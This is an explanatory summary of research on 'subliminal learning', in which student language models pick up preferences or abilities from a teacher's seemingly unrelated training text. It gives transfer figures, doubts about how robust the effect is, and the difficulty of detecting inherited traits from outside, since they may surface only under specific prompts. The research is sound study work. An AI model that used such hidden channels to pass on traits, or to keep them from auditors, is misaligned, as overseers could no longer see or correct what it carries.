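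The clearest results came from students that shared a base model with their teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two explanations. One is that words and numbers can become linked inside a model, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. The other is that the signal seems to depend on a few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens, and the effect mostly disappears when training skips those positions.

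Abilities can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, to about 44%, after training on answers to general instructions from a model that was better at counting letters. A control trained on the untuned model's answers to the same prompts did not improve. A student built on a different company's base model also did not improve, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its own control.

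Models may not need to share a base model for a trait to pass between them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some with different architectures but similar tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found weaker transfer across models and suggests that the signal relies partly on features specific to each model.

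Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. The effect appeared at some settings of LoRA, which trains only added weights, and disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same opening instructions used in its training, but in only 13% when tested without any. The rate before training was 9%.

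An outsider who compares two models on ordinary prompts could therefore miss an inherited trait, because the student's training text doesn't indicate what to ask about and the trait may appear only after particular instructions. Planting a harmless preference and looking for it in suspected clones would be a poor substitute for a watermark, since the preference may not pass to a different base model and it is not known how often unrelated models would show it by chance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to read such traits directly from the changes that training made to the student's weights, but this requires the weights and the base model, which the developer of a closed model does not release.
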